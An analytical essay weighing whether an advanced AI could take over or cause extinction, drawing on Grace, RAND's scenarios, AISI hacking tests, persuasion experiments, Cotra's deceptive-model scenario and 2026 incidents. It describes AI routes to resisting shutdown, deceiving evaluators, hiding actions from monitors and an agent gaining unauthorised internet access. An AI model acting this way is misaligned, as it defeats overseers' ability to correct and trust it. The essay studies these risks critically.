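Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, makes a more serious objection to the ape comparison, arguing that human power doesn't come mainly from individual intelligence. She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, who lives much like a modern genius, can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob has inherited what millions of earlier people worked out and belongs to a society that coordinates through banks and instant messages.

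Cegłowski similarly says that Intel's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to make microchips again. Research on what makes humans unusual also gives this view some support. Chimpanzees have better working memory than humans. Vinding, in *Consciousness*, reports that researchers find three main mental differences between the two species: humans can learn language, rely heavily on learning from each other, and are highly cooperative within their group.

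The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann, who was famous for his intelligence. Grace concludes that people who expect an AI somewhat smarter than a human to invent far better weapons by itself may be wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand, because they are comparing one mind with the output of a whole society. A system twice as intelligent as any person could buy a somewhat larger share of the technology everyone else has, rather than get technology twice as good, and it could do so only if somebody paid it. Grace expects that the money would normally go to the owners of AI systems instead.

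Grace also looks at how much intelligence helps people gain income and political office. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and elected politicians are only slightly smarter than the people they represent. Defenders can reply that all humans are too similar for such comparisons to reveal much. Grace doubts this because people differ widely in chess ability. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 rating points apart, while random moves and amateur play are perhaps 400 to 2,800 points apart, though she takes the latter figures from guesses on a chess forum. Her income figures describe people who mostly obey the law in a society that protects the less intelligent from the more intelligent, so they can't show what a system could gain by breaking the rules unnoticed.

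Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and they attribute humanity's growing power more to technology than to any change in the brain. They argue that AI can add to human power as earlier tools did, so a more capable AI is not automatically a more powerful rival.

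Bostrom could accept much of this. He too thinks that human success came through social organisation and accumulated advances, and attributes both to the brain. Grace thinks an AI could probably use what humanity has accumulated. Her best guess is that AI systems would easily beat humans at extracting knowledge from what people have written and at coordinating with each other, which would put them in an even stronger position than a comparison of individual intelligence suggests. But some knowledge isn't written down. A factory's owner benefits from its designers' work without having to understand it, and an AI gets no such benefit unless someone gives it a factory. People's power also varies enormously with whether they have a job, legal rights or a public that listens to them, and humans can decide how much of this to give an AI.

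Grace's objection therefore weakens the claim that one moderately superhuman mind would quickly defeat everyone, but it doesn't settle what a much larger quantity of machine thinking could do. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that existing work already answers her points or that they don't apply to a slightly different version of the argument. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* avoids the Manhattan Project comparison by considering a huge population of human-level AIs instead of a single genius. Grace thinks that AI systems with slightly more total ability than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but that systems equal to a million modern civilisations probably could.

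### Can a system think its way past every limit?

Self-improvement is supposed to get a system from the first of these cases to the second. Bostrom models it with a simple equation, in which the rate of growth in intelligence equals the effort put into improving the system divided by the system's resistance to improvement. He calls the effort "optimization power" and the resistance "recalcitrance":

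dI/dt = O / R

If a more intelligent system can put more effort into improving itself, O grows with I. If R stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. Benthall (2015) points out in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that R might grow too, because a system would make the easy improvements first and then have to search longer for each new one. For example, if O equals I and R is always 1, a system improves by 10 units a year at level 10 and by 100 at level 100. If R is instead I + 1, the system improves by about 0.9 units a year at level 10 and about 0.99 at level 100. The rate never reaches 1, so the system keeps getting more intelligent but there is no explosion.

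Benthall then asks which of these is more realistic for prediction, an ability that hacking and manipulation both partly depend on. He treats the system as a Bayesian reasoner, which starts with a probability for each hypothesis, called a prior, and updates it as data comes in. Such a system could predict better in four ways:

- It could calculate its updates more accurately, but only until they are perfect.
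- It could calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could start with a better prior, but it has no intelligent way to choose one without data.
- It could get better data, which has no obvious upper limit but has to come from the outside world.

He concludes that a system could improve itself only up to a point by rewriting its own code, and that it would then need new hardware and data, which depend on its surroundings.

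Benthall says his argument is not decisive, and the first two limits are less restrictive than they sound. Nobody knows how far above human ability a perfect reasoner on existing hardware would be, and a limit far above human ability would be no protection. His point about priors also depends heavily on the Bayesian model, which by definition treats the prior as whatever the system did not learn. The need for data is the strongest part of his case. A system can't find out how a particular guard behaves, or whether a new compound is stable, by improving its code. It has to collect the data itself or get it from someone who already has it.

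Gathering evidence from the world takes time. Cegłowski notes that events in the real world happen over seconds or longer, however fast a computer runs, and he expects the first AI to develop at a human pace because it would have to learn from humans. Grace describes, without predicting, a future in which science becomes extremely fast only in fields where thinking was the main bottleneck, and medicine is not one of them. A drug trial has to wait for results from patients. An AI can reduce the number of trials by choosing them well and can learn a great deal from published experiments, but a plan that depends on something new will probably need some tests.

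More thinking may also help little when a task has no room for improvement, or "headroom" as Grace calls it. The best human players of noughts and crosses already play perfectly, so a superintelligence couldn't beat them. Weather is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in conditions soon produce large differences in outcome, and Grace doubts that AI could forecast it much further ahead than people can. If human societies are also chaotic, long and complicated schemes would fail for reasons no planner could have foreseen.

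In a contest, though, a system only has to do better than its opponents, whose predictions are also limited. Grace recognises this and expects plenty of room to improve on human performance in competitive tasks, but she adds that the opponents would have AI tools of their own. A machine that makes art would have been much faster than a human artist in 2015, but hardly faster than a human artist in late 2022 who used an AI art program. One commenter on her essay replies that if AI is better than a human, then two AIs working together will beat a human working with an AI, because the human will only slow things down. That reply is convincing for rapid tasks such as defending a network, but less so for a decision that takes months, where a person loses little by stopping to consult a tool.

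### How much does each gain in intelligence buy?

Both sides accept that intelligence helps a system achieve its goals. They disagree about how much each further gain in intelligence would help in the real world, and whether the returns would level off before the system could overcome organised human opposition.

Grace separates two ideas that are easy to confuse. The first is that whoever has more control now will tend to have an even larger share later, which favours humans because they start with almost all the resources. The second is that the more intelligent party will gain ground even if its rival starts with more of everything else. The argument for takeover needs the second idea, and Grace says she knows of no reason to believe it. Humans did gain ground on other apes this way, but elephants have not done the same with mice, despite being more intelligent.

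The answer probably also differs between steps of a plan. Suppose a takeover requires five independent steps, each with a 90 percent chance of success, so that the whole plan has about a 59 percent chance. If greater intelligence made four of the steps certain, the plan's chance would rise to 90 percent. But if the fifth step had only a 10 percent chance and depended on something that thinking couldn't improve, such as whether a particular company connects the system to its factories, the plan's chance could never exceed 10 percent.

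Defenders of the argument would answer that an intelligent system would look for a plan without that step. Having many possible routes would help it most here. Ten independent routes with a 10 percent chance each would give it about a 65 percent chance that at least one works, but only if it could try them all. A failed attempt would probably alert people and could get the system shut down, so it might have only one try. It would then need good information about the people and machines in its way to know in advance which route would work. A system that already had wide access could collect this information quietly, but one with only a narrow connection to the outside world would have to take risks to get it.

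## What else would takeover or extinction need, and where do AI systems stand?

A plan to take over the world would probably include steps that better thinking can't complete. One detailed attempt to identify such steps is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the full RAND report behind Vermeer's article. Some of the requirements it lists apply only to extinction, which is harder than taking control.

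### What the RAND team could not rule out

One convincing scenario would have refuted the team's hypothesis and shown that AI is an extinction threat. This method can show that extinction is possible, but not how likely it is. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that forecasters often put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10 percent, and that his team doubted such figures were much use to policymakers.

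The team considered three ways AI could lead to nuclear war: a government could deliberately give it a part in launch decisions, it could deceive the people who make those decisions with political messages or false technical data, or it could gain control of the weapons without permission. The team concluded that it "could find no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction by these means, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length. Much of the obstacle is physical. Vermeer explains that there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland, and that even attacks on the areas with the most to burn would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. This doesn't rule out an AI starting a nuclear war. The Existential Risk Observatory points out in *Yes RAND AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*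 that the report treats deception and unauthorised control as serious risks.

The team was less sure about engineered disease, which it could neither rule out nor establish as a likely route to extinction. An AI would need human helpers or generally capable robots to do the physical work. Later it would need to reach isolated communities, when most of those helpers might be dead, so hired people could replace robots at the start of such a plan but probably not at the end.

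Deliberately heating the climate came closest to refuting the hypothesis. The necessary gases already exist, they stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, and the amount required weighs less than the world's annual plastic production. The team called this a true extinction threat but said it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it. A determined human organisation with a chemical industry might therefore also pose the clearest danger in the report.

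The team also recognised that an attacker could combine methods, so no single method would have to reach everybody, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Counting the survivors of one attack can therefore make extinction look harder to cause than it is. But the team concluded that extinction was not plausible in any of its three scenarios unless somebody deliberately tried to cause it.

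The Existential Risk Observatory objects that a very advanced AI would have no reason to limit itself to three methods RAND researchers had thought of. One commenter on its article replies that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and that a critic should name a method the team missed. The Observatory is right that the report covers only known threats. But nobody can check an unknown method for obstacles, so anyone who relies on one is again assuming that the more intelligent side will find a way to win.

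### How much less a takeover needs

The Observatory mainly objects that conquerors rarely kill everybody. In 1940, German bombing killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01 percent of the Netherlands' 9 million inhabitants, and the country surrendered. An AI that wanted control could likewise try to show its strength and break organised resistance, which might require far fewer deaths than any of RAND's scenarios.

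The percentage leaves out the German army, which had already invaded and could have bombed other cities. The Dutch surrendered because they expected more bombing. An AI would need its own way to make a similar threat, such as weapons, control of essential services, or soldiers who obeyed it. Taking control is also different from keeping it. Allies that Germany had failed to defeat freed the Netherlands in 1945. If an AI took over the whole world, no such allies would remain, but defeating every government at once is much harder than defeating one small country.

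An argument for extinction must explain why several protections would all fail. People live nearly everywhere. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), which offers a framework for analysing such catastrophes, points out that people also depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees and may be able to adapt after their institutions collapse.

They separate the disaster from its permanent consequences with a standard rule of probability. Let C be a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation in which AI plays a part. Let E be a permanent loss, which could be extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, or lasting disempowerment. Q is the probability of avoiding all three if the catastrophe happens. Then:

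P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent. If humanity would have a 90 percent chance of avoiding permanent loss afterwards, the first term is 1 percent. If that chance were only 50 percent, the first term would be 5 percent, although the catastrophe would be no more likely. The last term covers permanent losses without any such catastrophe, including a gradual transfer of authority that people can no longer reverse. Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate any of these quantities, and the equation doesn't show that any of the outcomes could happen.

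It does show why the ability to recover matters so much after a single disaster, when survivors might still have the knowledge, tools and organisation to rebuild. After a lasting takeover, though, the AI would still be there and could prevent any recovery that conflicted with its goals. Even if everyone survived, Q would be close to zero, since permanent disempowerment counts as a loss.

### Why an AI might need people alive

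An AI that killed everyone would also lose the people who keep it running. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in their 2023 essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that AI systems don't compete with people for resources, because people supply them with energy, raw materials, chips and networks. To do without people, an AI would need full automation of mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories, data-centre construction, cable-laying and the supply chains that connect them. Until then, they argue, a superintelligence would presumably try to preserve humanity, because it would need people as much as people need oxygen-producing plants.

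The RAND team similarly concluded that in its disease scenario, the infrastructure AI currently depends on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died.

The argument that AI systems would depend on people uses the same reasoning as instrumental convergence. If a system with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on, it also has a reason to keep alive the people who maintain its power supply. But this dependence protects people less than the comparison with plants suggests, and it is a better argument against early extinction than against takeover. People depend on plants, yet they still clear forests and decide which crops to grow. Human rulers have always depended on the labour of those they ruled. An AI could likewise need human workers without needing them to be free, and it wouldn't need all eight billion people.

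The protection might also be temporary. An AI that expected to replace human workers would have a reason to keep them only until it had done so. An AI that would complete its goal by next week might not care whether anyone repaired its data centre next year. Richards and colleagues expect the path to full automation to be long, and they see each major step as a chance for people to intervene. Swoboda and colleagues call this argument "Checkpoints for Intervention". It works only if people can still intervene at those steps.

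Richards and colleagues also use plants to argue that intelligence doesn't decide which species survive. Plants diversified rapidly in the Late Devonian and changed the atmosphere, which scientists believe helped cause the extinction of three-quarters of all species. Many of those species were probably more intelligent than the plants. This is good evidence against a general rule that clever species eliminate less clever ones, but it is less reassuring about AI, because the plants did this without any intent. The RAND team found that extinction would have to be deliberate in its three scenarios, but those scenarios start from a world that people still run. If AI systems already controlled a fully automated industry and gave no weight to human survival, they might make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect of production.

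### What turns ability into power

Two copies of the same AI model can have very different amounts of power. A copy that can switch off parts of an electricity grid could cause a blackout directly, while one that just answers an engineer's questions could cause one only if the engineer acted on its bad advice.

Sienicki and Sienicki express this with a formula for "effective power":

P = F(c, a, r, d, k; η)

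In the formula, c stands for the relevant cognitive abilities, a for autonomy, r for access to resources, d for the authority that people delegate to the system, k for coordination and the links between systems, and η for the surroundings, including institutions and safeguards. Sienicki and Sienicki don't specify F, the function that combines these factors, or give a scale for any of them, so nobody can use the formula to calculate how powerful a system is. It is a checklist of things that can matter, and a system doesn't need all of them to be dangerous. A system with no autonomy could do serious harm if a malicious person followed its advice. More of one factor can also reduce risk, for example when extra computing power goes into monitoring.

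The checklist helps in interpreting test results. A typical test gives a model a task, some tools and a setting, then measures its cognitive abilities and perhaps its autonomy under those conditions. But the experimenter has already decided what the model can reach and who might stop it. In a real takeover, limited access and opposition would be some of the main obstacles.

### Hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, uses two kinds of hacking test. In one, called capture-the-flag, a model has to find and exploit a weakness to obtain a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

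These tasks test separate skills, while a real attack links many steps together. AISI therefore built "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. In AISI's May 2026 results, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed this attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The same version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the second range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

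The tests were much easier than a real attack on a well-defended organisation. The networks were small, and the model started with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. As AISI acknowledges, there were no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also says, in a summary quoted in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, that the evaluators explicitly told the model to attack. The results are therefore not evidence that it would choose to attack without instructions.

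Succeeding in 6 of 10 attempts is impressive when failure has no consequences. But suppose a plan required control of five separate networks, and each attack had a 60 percent chance of success. If the attacks were independent, the chance of all five succeeding on the first try would be only about 8 percent. Active defenders would probably reduce it further. An AI that only needed money or computing power would have an easier task, because it could target only badly defended networks. The tests are better evidence that an AI could get its first resources this way than that it could defeat a government.

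The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* (June 2026) describes recent models as a step-change in cyber capability, but warns that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real-world use. It also says the government is exploring using advanced AI to defend its own networks, so an attacking AI might face defenders with similar tools. Still, hacking results can become outdated quickly. AISI cites findings that imply a doubling time of 4.2 months on software tasks since late 2024.

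### Persuasion

An AI that can't act physically would need people to act for it, so its ability to persuade them matters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with increasingly skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people they tried to persuade.

In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with an AI or a human, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The experimenters gave the human side considerable help. They chose 87 of the ordinary persuaders through a tournament that began with 1,154 people. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the topics,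 paid them to prepare, and offered prizes of up to £1,000.

In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after about eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The table shows how much each group changed people's views compared with the control group, and how much more the AI changed them.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
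|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the estimate for AI. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. In a later experiment that tested behaviour as well as opinions, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

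The second experiment also tested why the AI did better. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of similar length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This suggests the AI's advantage came from providing more information more quickly. The AI showed little sign of an insight into human psychology that would let it control people with a few well-chosen words. Speed would still help an AI outside the experiment, since it could hold long conversations with thousands of people at once.

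A takeover would require a different kind of persuasion. The participants changed their opinions about policy or gave to a well-known charity, both of which are harmless. A guard asked by an AI to open a door could consult colleagues and might lose their job for agreeing. The experiments used only text and didn't test whether the AI could keep a plan secret while recruiting people for it, which is part of RAND's requirement about deceiving humans and avoiding detection.

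Secrecy matters because asking more people for help also raises the risk of exposure. Suppose an AI asks 10,000 people to help with something plainly criminal. If 1 in 1,000 agrees and 1 in 100 tells the police, the AI gets 10 helpers and is reported 100 times. It would do better to divide the work into harmless-looking jobs, if its plan allowed this.

### Biology and chemistry

Software can already propose dangerous substances. Swoboda and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Urbina and colleagues repurposed a drug-design AI system to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some potentially deadlier than known weapons. Swoboda and colleagues think similar methods could apply to biological agents, and that language models could give expert knowledge to people who lack it.

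To turn a list of molecules into a weapon, somebody would have to make a substance, find out whether it behaves as the software predicts, and find a way to use it. Knowledge helps with each step, but laboratory work also takes equipment and practice, so written biology exams are poor evidence of what a model enables people to do. A better test would ask beginners to carry out harmless laboratory work, some using AI and others only ordinary sources. Even if AI helped them a great deal, this would mainly show that it could assist a person who already wanted to cause harm, not that it could organise the work itself, recruit people to do it, and keep them from realising what they were making.

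A working weapon wouldn't necessarily give an AI control either. A disease that spread unchecked would endanger the workers the AI depended on. The AI might threaten to release one, but it would first have to survive people's attempts to shut it down.

### Running without people

The RAND team's requirement that an AI survive without human maintainers covers two abilities, keeping its software running and keeping the computers running. An AI might keep its software running by copying itself to other computers, so that deleting one copy didn't stop the rest. AISI's hacking results are relevant because breaking into networks could help it find those computers, but taking control of a simulated network is a different task from installing a large model on a network and running it unnoticed. Every copy would also need electricity, cooling and eventually new parts, so even a thousand copies would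 still depend on human workers. A test in which a model copied itself to a new server would measure only the first of these abilities.

The second ability depends on robots and automated industry. Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that robotics was developing much more slowly than AI and would probably continue to do so, because software can be copied almost instantly and improved automatically, while physical machines can't. We therefore can't judge from the speed of AI progress how soon machines could run a mine or a chip factory. Researchers at RAND are less reassuring in a separate paper for policymakers, warning that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. But they expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most contexts, and think that existing safety practices could reduce those risks if properly applied.

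These claims are compatible. Factories might take years to make robots common for ordinary commercial reasons, but better software could then quickly make those robots more useful to an AI that gained control of them. The number of robots matters less than what they can do, though. A million delivery robots would be little help in replacing a failed transformer at a power station. To manage without people, an AI would need machines that could do every essential job in the supply chain, including building and repairing the machines themselves. People still work at every stage of that chain, from the mines to the data centres.

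An AI wouldn't need any of these machines to take over if it could make people keep working. It could leave the existing staff running the power stations and factories, as human conquerors have often done, and automate the work later.

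## Would people give AI systems the access, and could they take it back?

An AI system that depends on human workers also depends on people's decisions about whether to build it, what to connect it to and how long to leave it running. Some critics of the instrumental-goal argument find this reassuring because they expect people to stop before the system becomes dangerous. Defenders expect people to give it access voluntarily, since a system that can do more is worth more to its owner.

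### Five chances to stop

The psychologist Steven Pinker puts the critics' case briefly in his book *Enlightenment Now*. He imagines a "Doomsday Computer" that is "malevolent, universally empowered, always on, and tamperproof", and advises people not to build one. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, took a similar view in 2016, when an interviewer raised the possibility of AI causing extinction and he asked whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. By 2023 Schmidt saw AI as an existential risk, though he worried mainly about malicious people using it.

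Swoboda and colleagues combine these remarks with the argument by Richards and colleagues that AI depends on people for its power, chips and repairs. In the resulting "Checkpoints for Intervention" argument, a superintelligence has to get past several checkpoints before it can threaten humanity:

1. People decide whether to build it.
2. They decide whether to give up control of the resources it needs to exist and function.
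3. They decide whether to develop a fully automated economy.
4. They decide whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction or biological warfare.
5. They can shut it down if it starts to pose a threat.

People can intervene at each checkpoint. According to the argument, they can therefore prevent the catastrophe by making appropriate decisions.

This conclusion is only about what people can do. They could have several opportunities to prevent a catastrophe and miss them all because nobody notices the warning signs. To show that a catastrophe is unlikely, the argument would also need a premise that people will use at least one of those opportunities.

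People would have five chances to stop the system, but those chances probably aren't independent. A company that builds the system because a competitor is close behind will face the same pressure when it decides how much access to allow. If people had a 50 percent chance of stopping the system at each checkpoint, and the checkpoints were independent, it would get past all five only about 3 percent of the time. In the extreme case, where one cause decides the result at every checkpoint, it would get past all five 50 percent of the time, and adding a sixth wouldn't help.

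Pinker's advice is also harder to follow than it sounds, because people could build most of a Doomsday Computer without deciding to. No company would set out to build one, but customers will pay for several of its properties. A bank, for example, would want an AI agent to be available at all hours, secure against tampering, and authorised to do the whole job.

### Can a superintelligence get past the later checkpoints?

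Swoboda and colleagues think every checkpoint after the decision to build fails, because a superintelligence could do more than the argument assumes. They start with Bostrom's definition, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, and infer that such a system would probably find ways to get resources without human help. It could make money by trading, sway public opinion with persuasive content and fake identities, and hack into military networks through flaws nobody else had discovered. It would also expect people to try to shut it down, so it could store copies of itself in many places or deter them by threatening to cause damage.

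This reply depends on inferring access from cognitive performance, which is the step disputed in the feasibility objection. Each of these actions requires something that the definition doesn't provide. The system needs an account and starting money to trade, and a connection to other computers powerful enough to run it to copy itself. A superintelligence on an isolated machine, whose operators read its answers on paper, would fit Bostrom's definition without having any of these things. It might persuade its operators to connect it to a network, but its success would depend partly on them and the rules they work under.

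The reply is much stronger if the system already has an internet connection and millions of users. This assumption about deployment is reasonable for a commercial product, but anyone who relies on it has accepted the objector's point that intelligence is not enough, and is arguing that the other conditions will also be met.

One obstacle to shutdown doesn't require superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues suggest that a system might integrate itself so deeply into power grids, financial networks and communications that switching it off would cause widespread disruption. The companies that run these networks could create the same dependence themselves by adopting a much less intelligent system to save money. A hospital that had moved its patient records, staff rotas and drug orders onto one AI system couldn't switch it off every time someone became suspicious.

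Access can also outlast the system people gave it to. When a company replaces a model with a better one, it may let the new model use the old one's accounts and permissions. People might then decide how much access to give while the system is weak, and never reconsider that decision.

### Would people recognise the danger and cooperate?

Swoboda and colleagues think the most promising checkpoint is the decision whether to build a superintelligence. But that checkpoint protects people only if they can tell that they are about to build something dangerous and everyone able to build it agrees not to.

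Experts may struggle to recognize a dangerous AI model because models have sometimes developed abilities that nobody predicted, and developers still understand little about how their models work. Tools for examining a model's inner workings can also produce explanations that are plausible but wrong. Experts might therefore not agree that a model is dangerous until somebody has built it. OpenAI acknowledged a related problem in November 2026, when it said that its models had become harder to monitor as they became more capable, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

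As evidence against cooperation, Swoboda and colleagues cite the response to a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation. The letter called for a six-month pause in AI development, but no leading AI company joined. Swoboda and colleagues argue that if companies wouldn't pause when the profits from AI were still limited, there is no good reason to expect them to act responsibly when much more is at stake.

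This reply is better than the one about later checkpoints because it is based on how people and companies behave rather than on inferences from the word "superintelligence". Its prediction can also be tested against later events.

### Why people would hand over access

The simplest reason to give an AI system access is that it becomes more useful. If a system has permission to spend money, nobody has to take the time to place the orders it recommends. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competition will then push firms to give AI systems more access than they would like. For example, if a freight company has someone approve every route its AI system plans and its rival does not, the rival will be cheaper and faster, and the careful company may have to copy it or close.

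They describe other pressures to give AI systems access. A human expert needs years of training, whereas a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power. Companies that employ people must also follow minimum wage and safety rules, and few equivalent rules apply to AI. People may also stop learning a skill once they expect AI to take it over. This would make access harder to take back, because a company that wanted to return to human workers might no longer find any who could do the job.

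Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) describes how a company could give a dangerous system wide access because it performed well. In her scenario, a company called Magma trains a model called Alex on many kinds of tasks and rewards it when human evaluators approve of the results. During training, Alex has no direct access to the internet, and Magma's engineers can easily shut it down. Alex sometimes deceives its evaluators, but it learns that appearing safe at all times earns the most reward, so it passes every safety test. Magma then deploys many copies to do scientific research. They make discoveries so quickly that people no longer understand the details and can judge only whether things seem to be going well. The copies keep gaining power and eventually take control when they expect to succeed.

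In this story, Magma does check for safety, and its training removes faults that would stop it selling the model, such as prejudiced speech or a tendency to delete customers' code. Magma could therefore be sincerely concerned about safety and give Alex more access because it saw good results on every test it ran. If a copy of Alex tried to seize control too early and people stopped it, Magma's obvious response would be to penalise that behaviour in training. Cotra thinks this would probably make Alex more patient and its intentions harder to detect.

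Cotra assumes in her scenario that people don't try very hard to stop such a system, so the scenario is not evidence that they would fail. She stipulates that companies race to build the most powerful models they can and take only basic precautions against a takeover. She offers these assumptions as a starting point for discussion, without necessarily believing them. She expects that if enormously powerful AI is possible, somebody will race to build it, perhaps an authoritarian government, and everyone else will feel some pressure to get there first. But she thinks the world could coordinate to be more careful, with a lot of preparation.

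Cotra's scenario also clearly separates the laboratory from the outside world, for simplicity. She thinks it more likely that developers will keep training and improving their models over many years while people use them. This would give people more time to notice problems, but there would be no single moment of release when somebody had to decide whether the system was safe.

### Losing control without a takeover

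The decision to automate the whole economy wouldn't happen at an obvious moment either. It would consist of millions of smaller decisions by firms and governments, many of them sensible on their own, and nobody would be responsible for the total. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could permanently lose control in this way, which they call "gradual disempowerment", even if no AI system ever tried to take power.

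Their argument begins with two reasons why markets and governments currently serve people fairly well. People influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or refusing to buy a product. Less obviously, markets and governments also need people's work. Someone who buys a cup of coffee usually has the money because she can do useful work. In the United States, pay for labour has been about 60 percent of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 percent. If AI did most of the work, most of that money would by default no longer go to workers. A state that raised its taxes mainly from AI profits would also have less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

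People's deliberate influence would also weaken. A strike achieves little if the employer can replace the strikers with software. People could try to protect their position through the law, but companies that profited from replacing them would have more money to spend on changing the law and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think these effects would reinforce each other, so noticing the problem might not be enough to stop it.

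In a mild version of this future, people become richer while losing control. Suppose people direct 90 percent of the spending in an economy and AI systems direct the rest. If the economy grows tenfold and the human share falls to 18 percent, people have twice as much to spend, but AI systems direct more than four-fifths of the spending. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In a harsher version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford necessities.

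Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people would resist. He argues that such scenarios include only feedback that makes the problem worse, and show people sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. But expectations can change what happens. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and can make it fail even if its finances were sound. Similarly, people who expected AI to take their livelihoods might organise against it long before it did.

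Jedlička is right that a forecast should include opposition, but it's less clear that opposition would keep people in control. He expects that AI could lead to major social conflict, but says only that events might then branch, reverse or change suddenly. A government that felt threatened by protesters or by a rival country might rely on AI even more. If incomes kept rising, as in the mild version, many people might see little reason to protest until they had lost most of their influence.

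A small group of people who want power could also use obedient AI systems to seize it from everyone else. The checkpoints would then offer little protection, because the people with the authority to shut the systems down would be the ones using them.

### What AI companies did in 2026

By 2026, developers had given AI systems a large part in building better AI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers believed that much of the increase came from AI's help, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Some of this work needs little supervision. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes how Claude Mythos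 5 designed quantum circuits by proposing a design, getting feedback from an automated evaluator and trying again, without human input between rounds.

AI systems also gained access nobody meant to give them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found a flaw agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not verified this. Finding such flaws matters because people can't take back access they don't know a system has.

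OpenAI took back access when it discovered a problem. In September it paused training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. It then tightened its security, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI later said the pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards.

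This is good evidence against the most pessimistic interpretation of 2023, when companies refused to pause. AI was far more valuable by 2026, yet a leading company stopped training its best models without waiting for the others. But conditions were unusually favourable. The company had noticed the problem and could contain it, the pause lasted only until 1 October, and the affected model was a research model, so withdrawing its access didn't disrupt customers. OpenAI also had teams of AI agents test its new defences by trying to break out of them. The agents found previously unknown flaws, so the company was relying on AI even while it worked out how to restrict it.

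Anthropic slowed down without an incident to prompt it. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches human values and intentions). Anthropic also now waits 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. A commenter under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) points out that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

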